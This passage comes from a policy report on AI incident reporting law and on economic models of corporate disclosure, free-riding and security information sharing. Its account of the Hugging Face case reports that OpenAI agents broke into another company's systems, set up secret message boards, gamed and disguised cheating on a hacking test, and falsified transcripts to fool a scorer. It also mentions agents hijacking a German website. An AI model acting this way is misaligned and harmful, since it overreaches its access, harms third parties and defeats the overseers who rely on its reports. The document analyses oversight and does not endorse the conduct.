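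Mission Local reports that SB 53 also did not cover the later incidents that Anthropic and Meta disclosed. California's first annual summary may therefore omit the incidents from which the labs learned most in 2026.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy committee, also told the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Outsiders can't easily check, because incident reports are confidential. If the public never hears of a report, there may have been no qualifying incident, the lab may have failed to report one, or the state may have received a report and kept it private.

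State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the intrusion. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits, which SB 53 does not. Wiener has a stake in both bills and was running for Congress when he made the claim, but OpenAI's leaders, who opposed SB 1047, have since also called for a stronger SB 53.

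OpenAI did notify EU authorities about the incident, according to GovAI. The intrusion was more likely to be reportable in the EU than in California, because the EU's Code of Practice covers serious cybersecurity breaches even without mass casualties and sets a five-day deadline for reporting them. But OpenAI may have notified the EU as a precaution, so the notification does not prove that it had to. GovAI adds that the EU rules require neither an independent investigation nor routine sharing of the lessons with other developers, so rival labs gained no right to the information.

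### What California still has to decide

SB 53's supporters see it partly as a way to gather evidence for later laws. *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the problem the law addresses: lawmakers may entrench ineffective rules if they act early, or leave society exposed if they wait. The law relies on labs to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and it empowers government bodies to verify their claims.

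The Hugging Face case exposed a weakness in that plan, because the state cannot verify a claim about an incident it never hears about. Singer and colleagues say California will need to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and must decide how to sort the reports. It must also decide how detailed the published frameworks should be and which companies the rules should cover. Detailed frameworks would give rivals more to compare, even if incident reports stayed confidential.

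The report's writers know the system closely, and two have since taken jobs within it, one at the Office of Emergency Services and one at Anthropic. They regard SB 53 as a critical first step and say its approach has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois.

### The dispute over near misses

GovAI and the Frontier Model Forum disagree about whether the law should extend to near misses. Part of the difficulty is defining a near miss. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines an incident broadly, including any event that could have caused real-world harm but did not. It notes that, as of July 2025, experts had not agreed on a definition of an AI incident.

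Anthropic's July search shows how much the definition of a near miss matters. Anthropic would have had 141,006 near misses to report if the law counted every run in which a model could have reached the internet, but six if it counted only runs that ended in unauthorized access to a real organization's systems.

The Forum published its position in May 2026, before the summer's incidents. It thinks companies should share near misses voluntarily, and that they will stop sharing if they fear penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage. It wants definitions for mandatory reports to be tied to concrete thresholds or categories of harm, with input from the companies that must report.

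It also warns that short deadlines can produce unreliable reports if companies are expected to have already found the cause. Anthropic's July report somewhat supports this concern, because it was useful for starting searches but wrong about the cause. A law could require a brief warning first and an explanation later. SB 53 already accepts a brief first report but leaves the later explanation optional.

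In September, GovAI cited the summer's incidents as evidence in recommending that mandatory reporting cover near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. The second change may matter more for cases like the Hugging Face intrusion, which harmed another company and was a near miss only in the sense that it could have become a catastrophe. A law that added near misses could still exclude the intrusion if the exemption for evaluations remained broad.

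GovAI also recommends independent investigations of cases that are serious enough. The investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion depended on OpenAI's consent. OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from June 26 to July 13, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. Other labs could learn what the agents did during those 18 days but much less about why OpenAI had not stopped them earlier.

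The summer's events count against the voluntary system. OpenAI and Anthropic both belong to the Forum, whose sharing agreement covers dangerous capabilities in hacking and autonomous action. Yet Anthropic began its search after OpenAI's public announcement in July. If OpenAI had used the Forum to pass on the signs its staff saw in May, Anthropic could have started about two months earlier.

But a mandatory rule might have failed at the same point, because a company cannot report a near miss that its leaders have not recognized. GovAI recommends that the law specify the data that labs must preserve. That would help investigators reconstruct such cases later, but it would not by itself make a lab notice them sooner.

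The two positions are closer on candor than they first appear. GovAI proposes testing safe harbors, which would encourage early and frank reports by protecting companies from some of the consequences, and this would address much of the Forum's worry about penalties. GovAI also wants the law to ensure that lessons from reports reach the whole industry, which none of the current laws does. The Forum could share those lessons with its six members through its network, but other labs would need another way to get them.

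### The federal position

No federal law generally requires AI developers to disclose dangerous behavior by their models. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) describes rules that could apply in particular cases. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and rivals can read that disclosure. All 50 states have laws on breaches of personal data. A lab that discovers alarming behavior in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it if no data leaked and no investors or consumers were harmed.

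The main federal program is voluntary. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, asks labs to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, 2026). National security agencies would get early access to the models most capable of hacking, but the government would have no authority to approve or block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

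The program could pool knowledge within the government, since the same agencies could examine models from several labs. The administration finalized a framework for it over the summer, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote on October 13 that the framework was still unpublished. Conner also found it unclear which models the framework covered and whether it barred labs from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner calls the program a de facto licensing system, which suggests that labs may feel less free to refuse than the word "voluntary" implies.

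In the fall, the administration continued to favor cooperation over regulation. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the administration issued another order on September 29, along with an agreement with AI companies.

Several bills in Congress would create mandatory reporting. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would send incident reports to a new official in the Commerce Department. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, lists loss of control over a model as a reportable event without mentioning death or injury, so the Hugging Face intrusion might have qualified. The bill as introduced would also override the California, New York and Illinois laws, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, so one federal office would receive the reports that otherwise go to three states. The same source criticizes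 the bill for omitting whistleblower protections. Without them, employees who reported a problem their company had hidden could lose their jobs.

A House bill from June would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) is meant to improve how the government tracks AI security and safety incidents. Senate negotiators were also drafting a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

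The FRONTIER Act is pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee in the summer of 2026 had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

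OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) says the body is modeled on FINRA, through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. But brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, which a federal agency supervises. The three labs plan to run their body without government oversight, so a lab that did not want to share its incidents could decline to join.

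## Why developers withhold bad news and what a mandate changes

Developers withhold bad news when publishing it would hurt them more than staying silent. A lab that declines to join a standards body, or that reports no incidents to California, may have nothing to hide or a great deal. Economists have modeled the same choice for firms that sell products of unknown quality. Their models help explain when silence suggests that a firm has bad news, when it keeps that news hidden, and why a law requiring firms to disclose what they know can lead them to learn less.

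### Why silence should give a firm away

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately published versions of what economists now call the unraveling argument. In this argument, buyers treat silence as bad news, so all but the worst firms choose to disclose.

Suppose firms' quality is spread evenly between 0, the worst, and 1, the best. Each firm knows its own quality and can prove it for free, and buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. If every firm stayed silent, buyers would pay each one the average, 0.5. Any firm above 0.5, such as one of quality 0.8, would do better by disclosing.

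Once those firms have disclosed, buyers know that the silent firms have quality between 0 and 0.5, so they pay them 0.25. Firms between 0.25 and 0.5 now gain by disclosing, which lowers the price buyers pay the remaining silent firms to 0.125. After ten rounds, fewer than one firm in 1,000 is still silent. In the end, only a firm of quality 0 has no reason to disclose, and buyers can infer its quality from its silence.

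If AI labs behaved this way, they would publish their bad news without a law. But the argument assumes that disclosure is free, that outsiders know a lab has something to disclose, and that they draw the right conclusion when it discloses nothing.

### When silence pays

Robert Verrecchia analyzed costly disclosure in 1983. Suppose disclosure costs a firm c, and that firms below some threshold x stay silent. Their average quality is x/2, so buyers pay them x/2. A firm exactly at the threshold must do equally well either way:

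x − c = x/2, so x = 2c.

If the disclosure cost c is 0.1, the worst 20% of firms stay silent and buyers pay each of them 0.1. A firm of quality 0.15 would keep only 0.05 after paying to disclose, so it stays silent and accepts 0.1. At a cost of 0.25, half of all firms stay silent, and at 0.5 practically all do. An AI lab's disclosure costs could include lawsuits, or losses from revealing details that a rival could copy or an attacker could exploit.

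Buyers in this example correctly suspect every silent firm of being among the worst, so on average they are not fooled. That may be enough for a buyer deciding what to pay, but it helps a rival lab much less. The lab might rightly suspect that a competitor has had an incident and still not know what to look for in its own records.

Ronald Dye analyzed a different obstacle in 1985: outsiders may not know whether a firm has any information. Suppose half of all firms know their quality and half do not. An uninformed firm has nothing to disclose, so it is silent, and informed firms below a threshold t can hide among the uninformed. The silent group then consists of

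- uninformed firms, which make up 1/2 of all firms and have an average quality of 1/2
- informed firms below t, which make up t/2 of all firms and have an average quality of t/2.

The average quality of the whole silent group is

(1/4 + t²/4) / (1/2 + t/2) = (1 + t²) / (2 + 2t).

Buyers pay silent firms this amount, and an informed firm at the threshold t must do equally well by staying silent or disclosing. Setting this amount equal to t gives t² + 2t − 1 = 0, so t = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Informed firms below 0.41 stay silent even though disclosure is free.

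The same calculation works for other shares of informed firms:

| Share of firms that have information | Share of informed firms that stay silent | Chance that a silent firm is hiding something |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 29% |
| 75% | 33% | 50% |
| 90% | 24% | 68% |
| 99% | 9% | 90% |

After Anthropic's July 2026 search, outsiders could not tell whether the labs that said nothing had searched too. The table suggests that a fairly modest rule could help. If every lab had to state publicly whether it had searched, but not what it found, a lab with bad results could no longer pass for one that had never searched.

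### How people read silence

The unraveling argument also depends on a skeptical audience. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game. A sender with private information chose whether to disclose it, and a receiver then chose an action. The experimenters also asked both players what they believed, to distinguish mistaken beliefs from poor decisions.

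Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. How much they withheld closely tracked how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Unless they got repeated feedback, many receivers were not skeptical enough about what senders had withheld, so the senders who withheld information were mostly right to expect too little skepticism.

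In the earlier example, suppose instead that disclosure is free and every firm is informed, but a fraction n of buyers assume that a silent firm is average while the rest reason correctly. The threshold for silence becomes n/(1 + n). If a quarter of buyers are naive, the worst 20% of firms stay silent, the same share as with a disclosure cost of 0.1.

A laboratory game differs greatly from the situation of an AI lab, whose audience includes regulators and rival safety teams. These readers have more expertise than the players did, but they may get less of the feedback that made players skeptical. Someone who takes a lab's silence as a good sign may never learn about the incident the lab withheld. A VoxEU column on disclosure concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what it can mean when a company doesn't disclose information.

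### What it takes to enforce a mandate

A mandate makes silence illegal for a firm that has information, but it also makes buyers more likely to believe that a silent firm has nothing to report. If nearly all informed firms comply, buyers pay a silent firm the average of 0.5. A firm of quality 0 can then gain 0.5 by illegally staying silent, compared with 0.41 from staying silent in Dye's example without a mandate.

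To deter that firm, the expected penalty must be at least 0.5. If the authorities catch one violator in ten, the penalty must be at least 5, which is five times the difference in value between the best firm and the worst. For the largest labs, California's maximum fine of $1 million looks small by this standard. A lab caught hiding an incident would also lose public trust and might face lawsuits, and these could easily cost it more than the fine.

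The chance of being caught depends on who else knows, so it is lowest for a worrying test result that never left the lab.

### Why a mandate can discourage testing

A firm can avoid a duty to disclose bad results by not running the test. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) model firms that each decide whether to pay to learn how much harm their product will cause. Under voluntary disclosure, a firm that gets a bad result can keep quiet, because customers cannot tell whether it ran the test. Under a mandate, it has to publish the result, so the test is worth less and fewer firms pay for it.

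Dye's example gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. An untested firm gets 0.41, the price for a firm that stays silent. A firm that tests gets a price equal to its true quality if the result is above 0.41, and can stay silent and still get 0.41 if the result is worse. That averages 0.59, so the test is worth about 0.17 to the firm. Under a fully enforced mandate, a firm gets 0.5 on average whether or not it tests, so the test is worth nothing to it. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, the test keeps some value under a mandate because a firm that knows the risk can set a more profitable price.

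An earlier paper by Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) examined testing that costs nothing. A disclosure mandate can stop firms from running even a free test. Suppose first that there is no mandate and that buyers believe no firm has tested. They pay silent firms 0.5. A firm could then test in secret, publish any result above 0.5 and hide the rest, which would earn it 0.625 on average. Buyers will anticipate this and assume that every firm has tested. They then take silence as a sign of a bad result, and the results come out by unraveling.

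With a mandate, silence becomes credible evidence that a firm did not test. A firm that skips the test gets 0.5 for certain, while one that tests gets 0.5 on average but might get almost nothing, so a firm that dislikes risk will not test even though the test is free.

Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. A mandate makes firms release more of what they know but gives them less reason to learn it. In Dye's example, half of all firms have tested and 59% of those choose to publish, so the public sees results from about 29% of firms. A mandate would therefore increase the number of published results unless it cut the share of firms that test from 50% to below about 29%.

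For pooling knowledge of AI risk, the trade-off favors a mandate more than it does in their model. When voluntary disclosure does better in the model, it's because customers hear more good news and buy more of the safer products. Bad news, which other labs need most, still stays hidden. On the other hand, a lab that discovers a danger can fix it without telling anyone. If a mandate leads the lab not to test, not even the lab finds the danger.

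AI labs would still have some reasons to test under a mandate. The economic model assumes that a test affects profits only through what customers will pay, but a lab also needs tests to find out whether its AI system works at all, and many of the same tests reveal dangers. A mandate is most likely to discourage tests whose only likely result is bad news, such as a search through old records for break-ins that no victim has noticed.

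To keep their model simple, Polinsky and Shavell assume that every firm makes a different product, so one firm's results give no information about another's. This leaves out an important complication for AI labs, because rivals can use what a lab discovers without sharing the cost.

Legal liability changes the result if firms must compensate customers for all harm, however careful the firms were. Customers then no longer need to worry about the risk, so the two disclosure rules have the same effect. This is of limited use for the catastrophes that AI laws cover, since a company cannot pay for damage that exceeds its assets.

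### Whether a duty to test solves the problem

The law could require the tests as well, but Polinsky and Shavell say that in practice regulators know too little to regulate well how firms gather information. They agree in principle that if the government could do this perfectly, it should also make firms disclose what they find.

US rules require manufacturers to test bicycle brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one, and don't require them to test how long the brake cables last. Manufacturers must test whether a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes, but they don't have to test it for longer or check whether the smoke is toxic. If regulators leave such gaps for bicycles and mattresses, they will probably leave larger ones for AI models, whose abilities change with each release.

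Required tests also have to cover the right risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety plans of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other high-risk industries. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, because their plans concentrate on a few familiar categories such as biological weapons and hacking. A list of tests required by law would probably start with the same categories. A company could pass every test on it without checking whether its agents had set up a secret message board, as OpenAI's did.

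A duty to test therefore only partly solves the problem. It works best for dangers that regulators can already describe. For other dangers, regulators have to rely on labs' willingness to look, which a disclosure mandate may weaken.

### How firms can comply without revealing much

Disclosure laws often leave the firm to decide when it has something to report. Publicly traded US companies have four days to disclose a cybersecurity incident, but that period starts only when the company decides the incident is material, so taking longer to decide postpones the deadline. California's rule on deceptive models also leaves the first judgment to the lab.

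Other industries had disclosure duties for decades, and disputes about hidden risks continued. Polinsky and Shavell point to lawsuits accusing makers of drugs, medical devices, cars and tobacco of nondisclosure. Lawsuits give only a rough idea of how common nondisclosure is, because some accusations are wrong and successful concealment never reaches a court.

A lab can also publish a document that is too vague to check. Stelling and colleagues gave the twelve safety plans a median score of 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. Under many plans, a company "may consider" a major step such as pausing development, and some plans leave unclear who makes the final decision. Several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, so they could all lower their standards together without breaking their own rules.

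Some of the plans also became weaker over time without clear justification. The companies did not always explain their revisions, so outsiders could not easily tell whether a change was reasonable.

These scores do not prove that the companies were hiding anything. Stelling and colleagues say low scores may be natural in such a young field, and they assessed what companies had written rather than what they did. But a company that adopted the best practice found among its peers would score 54%, three times the median, so the companies could have been more specific using methods that already existed.

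Ezell and Bucknall, in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, draw on the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries to describe how AI developers could keep knowledge of risk from spreading. A company can influence what research is done, control who sees the results, shape how much people trust the evidence, or avoid acknowledging a risk. A rule that requires companies to disclose existing documents mainly addresses their control over who sees the results. Ezell and Bucknall therefore also consider moving risk assessments outside the company, limiting confidentiality protections, protecting people who report risks, and requiring companies to run experiments.

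OpenAI had no legal duty to let outsiders study the Hugging Face intrusion, and it deserves credit for inviting them. But its terms show how much a company can control when it chooses its investigators and what they may examine.

### The limits on OpenAI's outside investigators

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another independent AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI between July 29 and August 16. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), describes the terms of the visit in unusual detail.

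OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. OpenAI requested the one about whether the evaluation itself had contributed to the misbehavior. The investigators could not assess whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern, how the behavior had arisen in training, how far the security breach extended, or how well OpenAI had investigated it. The 18-day window OpenAI chose also left out the unauthorized message boards its models had used since May and the models' continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after July 13.

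The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and had to request data. They could not run the research model that carried out most of the attack, and OpenAI said it had also closed that model to its own researchers. OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information except a general description of the scope and terms. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 excerpts of the agents' written reasoning, but OpenAI allowed it to publish only 30, citing intellectual property. METR paraphrased some of the others. It said OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond the redactions noted in the report.

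OpenAI was also generous in some respects. It had planned a two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. The number of agent transcripts available to them grew from about 285 to about 1,300, and they spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR traced a random sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them, and estimated from this that its transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant message board activity. METR called the exercise an excellent precedent.

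The investigation produced knowledge that other labs could use. METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked, so that they could disguise their cheating. It also found that they could already generate the answers to the hacking test within hours of setting up the message board, although news reports had described the attack as an attempt to steal those answers. The agents wrongly believed the scorer would read their transcripts, so they researched ways to falsify them. About 7% of the transcripts contained small successful falsifications. A lab that relies on transcripts to monitor its own agents has good reason to want to know this.

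OpenAI admitted in its own report that some early signals could have led to a faster response (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The report left out the exact prompt given to the agents and, unlike Hugging Face's published account, contained no code. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and could not check its claims. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the think tank Encode AI, told Mission Local that the investigators had done a good job but had hardly addressed OpenAI's organizational failures.

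METR took no payment from OpenAI, though it used about $400,000 in free computing credits. It acknowledged that the investigation might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this concern had affected some of its judgments in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. METR stands by its conclusions, but investigators who need an invitation have a reason to go easy on developers, which a legal right of entry would remove.

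Outsiders have discovered some things without developers' help. Mission Local reports that Reuters linked OpenAI to another incident in May, previously undisclosed, in which agents hijacked a German website. But members of Congress have demanded key records from OpenAI with little success.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Employees may also share what they know about risk with outside evaluators or with colleagues at other labs. In the fall of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on October 1. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on the case.

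OpenAI attributed the dismissals to a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with multiple violations (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). The company did not publish the details or connect the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face case.

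The researchers gave their own account on October 8 in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, say they never knowingly dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required, and deny leaking information about OpenAI's models to The Information. Each case is different:

- Korbak says OpenAI gave the reason verbally: the way Korbak had communicated with METR. The letter says that policies for the investigation were still developing at the time and that Korbak tried to follow them.
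- Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was access to an executive's email. According to the letter, Wang had received the access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and reported opening a sensitive message by accident within minutes.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models possible to monitor. The letter says that senior leaders knew about this work and that Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing material.

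Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI has repeatedly denied such allegations and says it has not abandoned its safety commitment.

The public evidence does not settle the dispute. Nearly all the details come from the researchers, who have an interest in how others see their conduct. OpenAI has said less, and a company can have legitimate reasons not to publish personnel records. Both accounts of Korbak's case could be partly true, since someone whose job was to talk to METR could still have shared more than the rules allowed. The dispute would then be over whether those rules were clear. OpenAI says they were, while the letter describes conduct that had been normal a month earlier.

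The dismissals could reduce sharing whatever OpenAI's motive was. An employee who doesn't know which conversations with an outside evaluator are allowed may avoid all of them. The letter asks OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with external safety organizations, which would help even if the company was right to dismiss all three. Labs also need to enforce some confidentiality, because a lab that expects leaks will show less to evaluators and its own staff.

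The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or give outside auditors much less access. OpenAI has not ended its work with METR. On November 16 it signed agreements with four independent assessors, including METR, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Mowshowitz welcomes the voluntary agreements but says they fall short of the "employee-level access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on September 12. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the program as much more restrictive than Altman promised. OpenAI presents it as fulfilling its commitments in its accord with the White House.

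The known terms vary. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of the company's internal alignment evaluations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine human control during training, evaluation and internal use. Apollo's access has defined limits, but OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo explain them publicly. This will help readers tell whether Apollo is silent about a danger because it found nothing or because it could not look.

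## Free-riding on other labs' safety testing

A lab that can read its rivals' test results for free has less reason to pay for its own tests. Economists call relying on others' work in this way free-riding. A free-riding lab wants the results but hopes another lab will pay for them, unlike a lab that avoids a test so as not to learn bad news. Disclosure laws could make free-riding easier by guaranteeing every lab access to what the others find.

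### One test and five labs

Suppose five labs use the same training method, and a single test can show whether the method is dangerous. The test costs 1.5, and knowing the result is worth 2 to each lab. If the labs keep their results private, each gains 0.5 by testing, so all five test and together spend 7.5 to learn the same fact.

If a law makes them publish their results, one test is enough for everyone, and each lab would prefer that another lab pay for it. Let p be the probability that each lab tests. A lab that tests gets 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 for certain. A lab that waits gets 2 for free unless the other four also wait, which has a probability of (1 − p)⁴. The labs are in equilibrium, meaning that none can gain by changing its behavior, when testing and waiting are equally good:

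0.5 = 2 − 2(1 − p)⁴, so 2(1 − p)⁴ = 1.5.

Each lab then tests with a probability p of about 7%, so the chance that nobody tests, (1 − p)⁵, is about 70%. The labs still gain 0.5 each on average, because they lose as much in knowledge as they save on testing. The public is worse off, because all five labs knew before the law whether the method was dangerous, and now there is a 70% chance that none of them does.

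Labs free-ride less when tests cost less. If the test costs 0.5, the chance that no lab runs it falls to 18%. At the original cost of 1.5, that chance rises with the number of labs, from 56% with two labs to 73% with ten.

The labs do much better if they can settle who will test, because there are also equilibria in which exactly one lab tests. That lab gains 0.5 and would get nothing if it stopped, while the other four each get 2 without testing and have no reason to start. But every lab would rather be one of the four, and a law that only requires publication does not determine which lab tests.

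A duty to test removes the uncertainty, though it can bring back the duplication:

| Arrangement | Chance that the labs learn the result | Total spending | Average gain per lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs keep results private | 100% | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| Labs must publish, and each decides separately whether to test | 30% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Labs must publish, and exactly one lab tests | 100% | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Every lab must run the test and publish | 100% | 7.5 | 0.5 |

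If all five labs have to run the same test, four of the tests are useful only as a check on the first. A law could instead assign each lab a different danger to test for. If every result were worth 2 to every lab, each lab would receive results worth 10 for the 1.5 it spends on its own test. But the regulator would have to know which dangers to assign.

### When another lab's result is a substitute

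A lab can free-ride only if a rival's result can replace its own, and often it can't, because labs train different models. Suppose a test costs 1.5, and a lab values a result about its own model at 2 but a rival's result at only 0.4. A lab that already had a rival's result would still gain 1.6 from running its own test, so all five labs would test. In this example, free-riding starts only when a rival's result is worth more than a quarter as much as the lab's own.

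Although disclosing a finished answer to a question that all labs share discourages them from doing their own testing, a warning about where to look can encourage it. Anthropic's July search, which followed OpenAI's announcement, is an example. Suppose such a search costs 1.5 and finding a hidden break-in is worth 10. A lab that sees a 5% chance of finding one expects a benefit of 0.5, which is less than the cost, so it does not search. If a rival's announcement raises the chance to 30%, the expected benefit rises to 3, and the lab searches.

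### Why firms disclose too little

A firm's disclosure can also help outsiders judge other firms, but the firm earns nothing from that help. Suppose disclosure costs a firm 2 and is worth 1 to that firm and 0.5 to each of four other firms. The total benefit is 3, but the firm stays silent because its own benefit is less than the cost.

In *Forcing Firms to Talk*, Admati and Pfleiderer (2000) modeled firms that choose how precisely to disclose information when disclosure is costly and has both private and social value. They found that voluntary disclosure is often socially inefficient. Requiring a minimum level of precision or subsidizing disclosure can help, but neither always does. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business's *Corporate disclosure how much regulation is useful*, their work followed a discussion of emerging markets, where firms pay more for capital because they release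 too little information.

Their theory also predicts that when regulated firms disclose more, unregulated firms disclose less. The state AI laws require less of smaller developers, so those developers might publish less of their own testing once they can point to the larger labs' results.

### What happens when firms share security information

Companies faced a similar problem with computer security in the early 2000s, when the US government encouraged industries to set up centers for sharing information about attacks. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models two firms that each decide how much to spend on security. If one firm shares what it learns, the other gets some protection for free.

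In the simplest version of the model, one firm's shared spending directly replaces another's own spending. Suppose two firms would each spend 10 without sharing, and each now shares half of what it learns. Each firm then cuts its spending to x, where x + 0.5x = 10, so x is about 6.7. Each is exactly as safe as before and spends a third less.

Security can also improve even when firms spend less. In another version of the model, a firm that spends x and receives y from its partner has a 1/[(x + 1)(y + 1)] chance of a breach. If a breach would cost 100, a firm on its own spends 9 and has a 10% chance of a breach. If both firms share three-quarters of what they learn, each spends 4 and receives 3, and the chance of a breach falls to 5%.

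But sharing can also make a firm less safe. In an example by Gordon and colleagues, a firm that receives help cuts its security spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and its chance of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm still benefits, because it saves more than it expects to lose from the extra breaches. An AI lab that made the same calculation might leave out harm to the public, so a spending cut that is efficient for the lab could still be bad for everyone else.

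The model's conclusion that sharing never raises security spending depends on the assumption that one firm's spending never makes the other's more productive. Anthropic's search is a counterexample to that assumption, because Anthropic learned what to look for from OpenAI's findings.

When the two firms can choose how much to share, the only equilibrium is for both to share nothing. If one firm shares more, the other spends less on security and so has less to share in return. Making them share solves only part of the problem, because the two firms together would still gain if either spent a little more. Gordon and colleagues propose charging each firm for the other's losses, minus the losses expected if both did what was best for the group. That requires someone to verify the losses and know how well each firm's spending protects it, which would be very hard for AI accidents that have never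 happened.

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, found conditions under which sharing raises security spending. In their model, customers trust a firm more when its competitor shares security information with it, so they buy more from it. When one firm shares more, its rival shares and invests more too. But a leak could expose the sharing firm's own breaches and drive customers away.

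Let s be the fraction of its information that a firm shares. If leaks cost it αs² in lost demand, the condition for the best level of sharing simplifies to

s = (b₂/b₁) × dt/(4α),

where t is the firm's security investment, d measures how much its sharing lifts demand for the rival's product, and b₂/b₁ measures how readily customers switch between the two products. If customers never switch, b₂ is zero and the firm shares nothing. Sharing lets the rival charge a higher price, which benefits the firm only if they compete for the same customers. If sharing reduced demand, d would be negative and the firms would again share nothing.

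Nobody knows whether d is positive for AI labs. Customers might trust labs more if they learned that the labs were sharing details of break-ins, or they might be alarmed by the number of break-ins.

### What compulsory accounts did to innovation in Europe

European accounting rules offer evidence on whether publication discourages firms from producing knowledge. The EU requires limited-liability companies to publish full accounts, including a report on their strategy, risks and research. Countries can exempt smaller private firms, and each sets its own size limits. For much of 2000 to 2018, the EU capped these limits at about €4 million in assets, €8 million in sales and 50 employees.

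Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke (2019), in *Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation*, estimated the effect of reporting rules by comparing countries with different size limits for exemption. In an industry made up mostly of mid-sized firms, many firms are exempt in a country with high limits and few in a country with low ones. Because some firms might stay small to avoid reporting, which would distort a simple comparison, the researchers applied each country's limits to a single Europe-wide distribution of firm sizes for each industry. Their main data on innovation came from a confidential survey, so firms had little reason to hide their research.

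Requiring another 10% of an industry's firms to report was associated with a 5% fall in the share of firms that innovate (from 40% to 38%, for example). The average firm also spent less on innovation, but total spending did not fall, because a few firms, mostly larger ones, spent more.

The rules hurt innovation at firms that had to publish and helped it at related firms, such as competitors, suppliers and customers. Firms developed fewer innovations themselves but did not imitate less. In a survey of European private firms that Breuer and colleagues cite, 48% said they had downloaded a competitor's accounts.

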